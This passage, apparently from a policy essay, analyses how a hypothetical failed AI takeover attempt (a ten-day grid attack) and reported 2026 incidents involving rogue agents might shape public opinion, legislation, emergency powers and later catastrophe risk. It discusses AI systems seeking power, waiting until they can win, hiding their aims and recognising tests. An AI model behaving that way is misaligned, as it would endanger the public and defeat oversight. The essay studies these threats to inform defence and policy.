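4. Sudden: the harm comes quickly enough that people don't get used to it.
5. Unexpected: it surprises the people whose minds need to change.
6. Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
7. Backlash: it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more AI.
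8. Ready response: somebody influential already has a workable policy to propose.

The authors judge three kinds of event against the first seven conditions. They leave out the eighth because it depends mostly on political preparation.

A pandemic that someone started with an AI's help would be sudden and shocking, but people might never connect it to AI. Scientists still disagree about where the 1918 flu began. Showing that a terrorist had used AI would be even harder, since the AI company might not have kept the conversations, or the terrorist might have split the work between several accounts and models. Researchers would probably also use AI to fight the disease, which would be an argument for building more AI.

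Military uses of AI are the least likely to provoke a backlash, because an army that sees a weapon work usually wants it too. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30%, which makes them attractive to other countries. Footage of armed robots controlling a crowd would upset people, but they might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than AI. Much other military use of AI is secret or has grown gradually, so it may never shock the public.

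Cyberattacks on essential services are more likely to provoke a strong public response. The Colonial Pipeline shutdown made a strong impression because drivers couldn't get gasoline, whereas the blackouts in Ukraine lasted only hours and were soon forgotten outside the security community. Investigators can sometimes show that attackers used AI, as they did after a breach of nine Mexican government agencies. But people are used to cyberattacks, and the authors expect most of the anger to turn into support for defensive AI.

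The eight conditions for an effective warning aren't independent, since a sudden disaster is usually visceral too. Treating them as independent can make such a warning look less likely than it is. If each had an independent 80% chance of being met, all eight would be met only 17% of the time. The paper also acknowledges that several smaller events might together serve as an effective warning, even if no single one could.

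### How the ten-day attack would score

The essay leaves rogue AI for later research, so the judgments in this table are not its authors'.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Disputed | An AI that wanted power might wait |
| Timely | Uncertain | A stronger AI might soon succeed |
| Visceral | Yes | People die in blackouts in several countries |
| Sudden | Yes | It starts in one night |
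| Unexpected | Mostly | AI agents have broken into companies before, but not to keep control of them |
| Attributed to AI | Uncertain | It depends on the surviving records |
| Backlash | Uncertain | People may be angry at AI but want it for defense |
| Ready response | Partly | Bills on shutdowns and reporting exist, but a halt has fewer backers |

The attack could produce more backlash than the essay's three examples because there is no terrorist or enemy army to hate. This reason no longer applies if people don't believe the AI acted by itself, so attribution matters more here than in most disasters.

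The preparation that Elmore recommends in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* could also make the attack less surprising. Someone who fully expected it would learn little from it, while someone who had never thought about AI takeover might see only a power failure. The most persuadable people may be those who had heard the argument and thought it far-fetched.

### What Americans thought before and after July 2026

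The incidents of 2026 are a small test of these ideas, although nobody is known to have died in them. The Associated Press and the research center NORC polled 2,140 American adults on September 24–28, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

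Americans had given similar answers before July, so the 64% may not be a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Fox News poll from January. The February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov asked about the pace of AI in early May (YouGov, 2026) and asked a similar question about three weeks later (YouGov, 2026).

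| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among people who chose one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

The last column matters because when more people are unsure, fewer are left to choose the other answers. On either measure, the September result is within the range of the earlier ones. The early May poll has the most similar set of answers, and its figure was seven points higher. Pollsters recruit and question people differently, so this doesn't show that worry fell, but there is no sign of a large rise.

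Asking the same question repeatedly is a better way to measure change. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier. That difference could be due to chance. The survey also ended on June 28, before the attack, so the next one should be more informative.

Democrats and Republicans may be moving apart on AI. In YouGov's late May poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September, AP-NORC found that about three quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about half of Republicans did. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The summer's incidents can't by themselves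 explain a three-year trend. But if fear of AI becomes a sign of party loyalty, a failed takeover attempt might mostly persuade people who were already worried.

Not everyone who thinks AI is moving too fast wants to stop it. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from mid-September, in which 48% supported pausing AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Among respondents on the left, 58% supported a pause, compared with 44% on the right.

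How much voters care about AI may have changed more than their opinions about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll from around the start of June in which 27% of registered voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. In a November exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers, taken together, had a major or crucial influence on which congressional candidate they chose, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

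The rise from 6% to 56% exaggerates the change, because voters can call many issues major but name only two as top issues. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, which many people dislike for reasons such as electricity prices. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists lost jobs, utility bills and children's safety as the AI issues that candidates campaigned on. Voters may have cared much more about AI by November without thinking much about takeover.

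*Warning shots*, an August 2026 essay, argues that public statements and less harmful incidents could prompt a political response without a catastrophe, because most people would care about the danger if they paid attention and understood it. The polls support part of this, since most Americans were uneasy about AI before July. They don't show that attention alone would bring costly limits on AI.

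### Organized opposition

Groups that protest against advanced AI itself have been small. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful models until developers know how to make them safe. Its demonstrations up to 2025 mostly drew dozens of people. Stop AI, based near San Francisco, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Neither group has achieved its goal.

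Wired reported that in November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside after a man once associated with Stop AI allegedly threatened to harm them. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence. Threats would probably become more common after a takeover attempt that killed people, because more of the public would see AI developers as a danger to their families. Violence would be wrong, and it would let companies and officials treat a political movement as a security problem.

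AI company employees have more direct influence than demonstrators. In a July letter with more than 1,000 signatures, they asked for ways to pace AI development rather than halt it. By mid-September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for pacing. The letter, the attack on Hugging Face, and public warnings from current and former Anthropic employees may all have contributed. After the ten-day attack, employees could also refuse to work on the next model, which a company would find harder to ignore than a demonstration.

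Campaigns against data centers have achieved the most. In YouGov's late May poll, 60% of Americans opposed building a data center in their community, including about half of Republicans. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centers and also called for a pause on AI development.

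Most of these voters were probably not thinking about rogue AI. In one survey described by RealClearPolling, 29% of respondents were most concerned about higher electricity costs and 24% about blackouts. But the campaigns have organizers and have won before, and they would still have their own reasons to oppose AI companies after the attack left the news. Coal miners' unions played a similar role against nuclear power after Chernobyl. A company that can't build in Michigan may build elsewhere, though, so local victories may do little to slow development of the most powerful models.

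### How governments responded in 2026

In September 2026, after a week of warnings from AI company leaders, the House leaders of the two parties disagreed about whether Congress should act. Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted immediate action to slow AI down. Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) also reports that most members were about to leave Washington until after the November election.

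President Trump also opposed a slowdown, citing competition with China. On September 29, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that he vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. In the AP-NORC poll taken just before, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of the issue.

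Trump was more willing to talk to China. After he met President Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about advanced AI, with another exchange due by November. During the ten-day attack, such a channel would let each government quickly deny responsibility, although the other might not believe the denial. The channel would do less to stop the race, because neither country has agreed to limit what it builds.

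In the November elections, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at least 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a *filibuster*, a delaying tactic, so the Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. An AI law that Trump opposed would therefore need far more Republican support than one he would sign.

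Congress can investigate without the president's signature. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* predicts hearings early in 2027, and reports that House Democrats have asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a group that plans to advise Congress whenever an AI system malfunctions, but neither the request nor the group forces a company to change what it builds.

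By December 1, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had drafted with Republican Jay Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the new version would require more reporting of safety incidents, along with audits when companies use AI to help build new models. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. No federal law limiting the development of powerful AI had passed by then, more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face. This gives little support to the expectation that warnings bring restraint, but the incidents up to then had done far less harm than the ten-day attack would.

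California and New York passed AI laws before the July attack, so neither law was a response to it. California's 2025 law requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The Trump administration wants federal rules to override state ones, which is called *preemption*. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an earlier attempt to block state AI laws (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws*). Preemption is even less likely under the new Congress, so a state could probably respond to a disaster while Congress was still arguing.

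### When anger misses its target

People could easily blame the ten-day attack on a foreign government. Suppose officials initially think there is a 5% chance that a large cyberattack comes from an AI acting alone. They notice that the attacker works faster than any human team, which they consider ten times as likely if an AI is acting alone as otherwise. Their estimate rises to only about 34%, so they still think someone else is probably responsible. Even 34% may be too high, because a foreign government using AI could be just as fast.

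Officials might not be able to wait for better evidence. OpenAI didn't trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until a week after it ended. In a ten-day attack, the public would want somebody to blame by the second morning. If a president accused China in the first week, admitting the mistake later would be embarrassing, and some voters would never hear the correction. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* warns that political groups now get such different information that they effectively live in different realities. These groups might still disagree about who was responsible even after investigators published the agent's records.

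The public may also find it easier to believe that people were behind the attack than that an AI acted on its own. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but that they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. If a company blamed the attack on misuse, its explanation would match what many Americans already expected.

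Even people who correctly blamed the AI might support laws that did little to prevent another attempt. The table compares some likely proposals.

| Proposal after the attack | Would it make another attempt less likely? | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Better security for power grids | Slightly, if it deters an AI | Less damage |
| Sanctions on a wrongly blamed country | No | Less cooperation against the real attacker |
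| Local bans on data centers | Only if companies can't build elsewhere | Lower demand for electricity |
| Chip export bans | Not at American companies | Slower AI development in China |
| Required reports of AI incidents | Yes, if somebody acts on them | Better evidence for later laws |
| Safety audits before release | Yes, if auditors can detect hidden aims | Slower releases |
| Limits on training more powerful models | Probably | Lost benefits and pressure from rivals |

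The proposals near the top can still be worth adopting, since a secure power grid would save lives whoever attacked it. But lawmakers might pass one, tell voters they had dealt with the problem, and move on. Reporting rules seem the safest choice while the cause is uncertain, because they would help against both hackers and rogue AI.

Political attention can shift to a different problem, as it did with chip exports. In November 2026, a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage involving Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, strengthened an existing push to restrict sales to China. Johnson and Jeffries, who had disagreed about slowing AI down, both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. The restrictions may be good policy, but they mainly address the fear that China will catch up and would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July.

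### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

During the ten-day attack, governments might claim powers to search data centers, monitor who uses large amounts of computing power, and order companies to switch off their models. Officials would need some of these powers to find surviving copies of the agent, and they might want to keep the powers afterward.

Emergency powers have often continued after the original danger passed or changed. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency in November 1979 during the hostage crisis in Iran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the emergency was still in force in 2025 because every later president had renewed it. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. When it ended two years later, a new law had made versions of several of its powers permanent.

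In the United States, a president can renew a national emergency every year without asking Congress. Congress can pass a resolution to end one, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both houses. Emergency powers therefore tend to last. In 2019, Congress voted twice to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

A rogue AI would make this problem worse because nobody could prove the last copy was gone. Officials could always say that a copy might still be waiting, and they could be right. The government could meanwhile use the same powers to watch journalists or threaten an AI company that had criticized it.

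A law could instead make each power expire after, say, 90 days unless the legislature voted to renew it. Legislators could also require a judge's approval for searches and ask an independent body to report on what the government had found. If the agent was still active, officials should be able to persuade a majority to renew the powers.

Long-term limits on AI developers should not have expiry dates, however, because companies could wait until the public lost interest. Lawmakers should therefore put those limits in an ordinary law with a permanent regulator, separate from the emergency powers. They would have to draft both laws before an attack, since a legislature meeting during blackouts would probably pass whatever text was ready.

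## Whether a failed attempt makes a later catastrophe more or less likely

After the ten-day attack, people would want to know whether they were now safer from the next one. They could easily confuse this with the question of how much danger the attack had revealed.

A failed takeover attempt could be evidence about the risk of a later catastrophe and could also change that risk, much as a mild heart attack does with the risk of a fatal one. The mild attack is evidence of heart disease, so a doctor who learns of it will raise her estimate of the chance of a fatal attack. It may also lower that chance by frightening the patient into quitting smoking, or raise it by weakening the heart.

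### What the attack would reveal

Suppose that before a failed takeover attempt, people think there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard, meaning that ordinary training often leaves capable AIs with goals their developers would reject. They put the chance of seeing such an attempt at 40% if alignment is hard and 5% if it is easy. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, alignment is hard in 300, and a failed attempt occurs in 120 of those. It is easy in the other 700, and a failed attempt occurs in 35 of those. Alignment is therefore hard in 120 of the 155 worlds with a failed attempt, or about 77%.

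Someone who expects misaligned AIs to wait until they can win might replace the 40% with 10%. The attack would then raise their estimate of the chance that alignment is hard from 30% to only 46%. The attack would also be weaker evidence if investigators couldn't tell whether the AI had wanted power or was cheating on a task.

Now suppose that the chance of a later catastrophe, in which AI permanently disempowers humanity or wipes it out, is 12% if alignment is hard and 3% if it is easy. Before the attack, people should have put the overall risk at 5.7%. Afterward they should put it at about 10%, even if nobody changes anything. In this calculation, the estimate rises because the attack is evidence that alignment is hard, while the danger itself is the same as it was the day before.

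People should therefore judge the attack's effect by comparing the risk afterward with 10%, the risk in the same world if the attack had never happened. If their response cut the risk to 7%, the attack would have made a catastrophe less likely. But 7% is still higher than their original estimate of 5.7%, and a critic could easily mistake that increase for proof that the response had failed.

The failure of the attempt is also evidence, and it is partly reassuring. Suppose officials think their defenses are equally likely to be strong, stopping 90% of attempts, or weak, stopping 50%. After one attempt fails, the chance that the defenses are strong rises to 64%, and the chance that a similar attempt would succeed falls from 30% to 24%. The failure is only weak evidence about how the defenses would fare against a more capable AI. People may also feel more reassured than this calculation justifies.

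### How people react to near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. Depending on the version, the manager's decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure.

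In a second set of experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures but gave only some of them an extra paragraph about past near misses. People who knew about near misses tended to take the riskier option.

Their choice could be partly reasonable, since a machine that has survived several near misses may be sturdier than its designers thought. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, a minister could accept a 77% chance that alignment is hard and still feel less worried after watching an attack fail.

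People may become more or less cautious after a near miss, depending on how they describe it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined decisions about evacuating for a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen took more risks afterward, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Some people seem to have reacted in the first way to the attack on Hugging Face, since they were reassured by how little harm the agents had done.

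Tinsley and colleagues count an event as a near miss only if luck kept it from becoming a disaster, and they exclude last-minute rescues. The Hugging Face attack partly fits this definition, because a large share of the agents stopped at once for reasons nobody has found. The ten-day attack fits less well, because it ends when technicians cut the power, and people have died by then, so few would call it a success. But officials might treat it as a near miss for takeover and conclude that an AI can't really win.

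Detailed investigations could add to this problem. In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, Kirshner (2021) links risky choices after near misses to people's tendency to ignore how often events generally happen. He ran four studies to test whether focusing on the details of one case strengthens that tendency. An inquiry into a failed takeover attempt would contain many such details, and readers might learn exactly how this AI lost without learning how often others might try.

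These experiments tested individuals who had little or nothing to lose, so they are weak evidence about governments. They apply better to an engineer deciding whether to let a test continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026 after finding agents on a message board. Nobody has shown that earlier harmless alerts influenced that decision.

### What rocket launches show about larger failures

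In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied whether organizations that launch rockets learn more from failure or success. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. They used a statistical model to estimate how an organization's past successes and failures affected its chance of failing again.

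Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later, whereas past successes brought little improvement. They learned more from large failures, and little from small failures and near misses. After a year, they retained an estimated 89% of what they had learned from failures and 34% of what they had learned from successes. If they kept forgetting at the same rate, they would have lost about half of what they had learned from failures after six years.

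NASA's response to two shuttle launches shows how differently an organization can treat a near miss and a disaster. In October 2002, insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to follow up, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Three months later, foam struck Columbia during its launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members. NASA suspended flights, and investigators recommended 29 changes.

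However, the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's study among several that use a method which can show learning where there is none. The method estimates the chance of failure from an organization's running totals of successes and failures. Among an organization's attempts with the same number of earlier failures, any failure comes last and so follows the most successes. This makes past successes appear to raise the chance of failure, and the method offsets this by making past failures appear to lower it. When researchers applied the method to random data with no learning, it often showed strong evidence of learning.

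They then used a different method to study 111,719 American liver transplants. When a patient died within a day of surgery, they checked whether the next patient at the same hospital did too. That patient was about 70% more likely than usual to die within a day, though the estimate was very uncertain. The result shows no sign that hospitals learned from the first death, but the first death need not have caused the second, since both could have come from a problem the hospital hadn't noticed. Similarly, a failed takeover attempt could be followed by a successful one without having caused it.

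*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* acknowledges that the transplant study doesn't disprove the finding about rockets. The transplant study measured the effect of a death on the next ten operations at most, which is too soon for a long investigation to show results. The Columbia case also shows learning directly, because people can read the investigators' recommendations. The safest conclusion is that a disaster makes a serious investigation much more likely, but nobody has measured well how much safer the investigation makes the next attempt.

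Rocket engineers have two further advantages over people investigating an AI. They had 426 failures to learn from, while there might be only one or two failed takeover attempts before a successful one. Rockets also don't resist being fixed. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas an AI seeking power would work against the people trying to stop it. If the next AI has studied the investigators' report on the last attack, the lessons in it may be out of date.

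Blame can also stop an organization from learning. The management researcher Amy Edmondson asked executives what share of their organizations' failures were truly blameworthy. They usually said 2–5%, but admitted they treated 70–90% as if they were blameworthy. As a result, people often don't report failures. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* says that NASA staff reported few near misses around the time Columbia launched. An AI company facing lawsuits after the ten-day attack would have an even stronger reason to discourage its staff from writing down what went wrong.

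### How a failed attempt could lower the danger

The most valuable thing people could gain from a failed attempt is knowledge of the fault that caused it. Researchers now study misaligned goals mostly in artificial tests, which a model may recognize as tests. After a real attempt, they would have a model that had sought power when it thought it had a chance of keeping it. They could compare that model with earlier versions to learn when the misaligned goal appeared, and test whether their monitoring tools would have detected it.

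Better defenses could help even if nobody found the fault behind the first attack. Gruetzemacher argues that governments can start protecting infrastructure immediately, without first agreeing to slow AI development. He adds that officials will be more willing to order an emergency shutdown if they know society can survive it. A country that stored food and practiced running its power grid by hand after the first attack might therefore stop a second one days earlier.

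A failed attempt might also deter other AIs by showing them that people can win. This works only if failing is worse for them than being replaced. But an AI that learns from the failure may just put off attacking until it is stronger. Deterrence would then prevent an attempt that was likely to fail and leave a more dangerous one for later.

### How it could raise the danger

The attack could leave institutions less able to stop another one. A government that had just spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs would have less money for defenses, and its best engineers might be exhausted or have quit. If it had accused the wrong country or abused its emergency powers, fewer people would obey the next order to switch off their machines.

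Rebuilding could also give AI more control. Suppose a utility can't find enough engineers to restore its network, so it lets AI agents do the work and keeps them on afterward because they are cheaper. The next AI to attempt a takeover might then only need to compromise those agents, whereas the first had to get past human operators.

The AIs that remain might also be better at hiding their aims. Suppose that ten models secretly want power, eight of them rash and two patient. After the attack, developers find and remove seven of the rash ones. Patient models now make up two thirds of those left, up from a fifth. Removing the seven hasn't made anyone less safe, because there are fewer dangerous models. The danger rises only if people relax because the attacks have stopped, or if retraining teaches a rash model to wait.

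Fear after a failed attempt could make a later catastrophe more likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who found that as the risk of extinction rises, people become more impatient and invest less in reducing it. Someone who doubts there will be a future has less reason to pay to protect it. Their result concerns individuals, and governments may behave differently, but fatalism after the attack could weaken support for slow and expensive precautions.

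### Putting the routes together

The example below combines these effects, starting from the 10% risk people would face if the attack had never happened. All the numbers are invented to show how the reasoning works.

| What follows the attack | Probability | Risk of a later catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting restraint | 30% | 4% | 1.2% |
| Brief restraint | 50% | 10% | 5.0% |
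| Weaker institutions or a faster race | 20% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 10.2% |

The attack hardly changes the overall risk, although it has a large effect in half the cases. Lasting restraint lowers the overall risk by 1.8 percentage points, and a world that is weakened or racing faster raises it by 2. Small changes to the assumptions can therefore reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Risk of a later catastrophe |
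|---|---|
| Lasting restraint 40% likely, brief restraint 40% | 9.6% |
| Lasting restraint 20% likely, brief restraint 60% | 10.8% |
| Weakened or racing world 10% likely, brief restraint 60% | 9.2% |
| Weakened or racing world 30% likely, brief restraint 40% | 11.2% |
| Risk after brief restraint is 8% | 9.2% |
| Risk in a weakened or racing world is 40% | 14.2% |

If brief restraint leaves the risk at 10%, whether the failed attack raises or lowers the overall risk depends on how likely lasting restraint is compared with a weakened or racing world. Lasting restraint lowers the risk by 6 percentage points and a weakened or racing world raises it by 10, so the attack lowers the overall risk only if lasting restraint is more than about 1.67 times as likely. In the original example it is 1.5 times as likely, so the attack raises the risk.

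The last row has the largest effect because a bad response could add far more than 10 points to the risk, while even perfect restraint could remove only 10. If the risk in a weakened or racing world were 40%, lasting restraint would have to be five times as likely as that outcome to offset it. People who think the attack would do good overall therefore need to argue both that a good response is likely and that a disastrous one is unlikely.

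The estimate assumes a 10% risk if restraint is brief, which has a probability of 50%. Lowering that risk to 9.6% would bring the total back to the baseline. After earlier disasters, safety standards often outlasted the bans. If stricter checks remained after AI development resumed and could detect hidden aims, the attack could lower the overall risk, but checks that only made officials feel safer could raise it.

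Different views of the politics give quite different totals. Someone who expects the race to continue might give lasting restraint 10%, brief restraint 50% and the worse outcome 40%, for a total risk of 13.4%. Someone who expects governments to act might choose 50%, 40% and 10%, for a total risk of 8%. They could agree about what the attack had revealed and still disagree about whether it had made the world safer.

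### How the amount of damage could matter

A more damaging attempt could raise or lower the risk of a later catastrophe. Near-miss experiments suggest that people may learn too little from an attempt that does no harm, and the rocket study suggests that larger failures teach more. But beyond some point, extra damage would mostly destroy the institutions that have to learn. The next table gives invented probabilities for four attempts, using the same three levels of risk as the first.

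| Attempt | Lasting restraint | Brief restraint | Weakened or racing world | Risk of a later catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped in a laboratory | 5% | 90% | 5% | 10.2% |
| The ten-day attack | 30% | 50% | 20% | 10.2% |
| A million deaths, governments intact | 50% | 30% | 20% | 9.0% |
| Hundreds of millions of deaths | 30% | 10% | 60% | 14.2% |

The first two attempts have the same total for different reasons. The laboratory incident changes little, while the ten-day attack has large effects that nearly cancel out. The third attempt lowers the later risk most, but that is no reason to hope for it, because people would die, the 1.2-point fall from the ten-day attack is a guess, and governments could adopt the same limits without any deaths.

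The bottom row has the least evidence, because none of the studies covers a disaster that cripples the organizations expected to learn from it. The third row may be too hopeful, since COVID-19 killed far more people but did not quickly lead to tighter limits on risky virus research.
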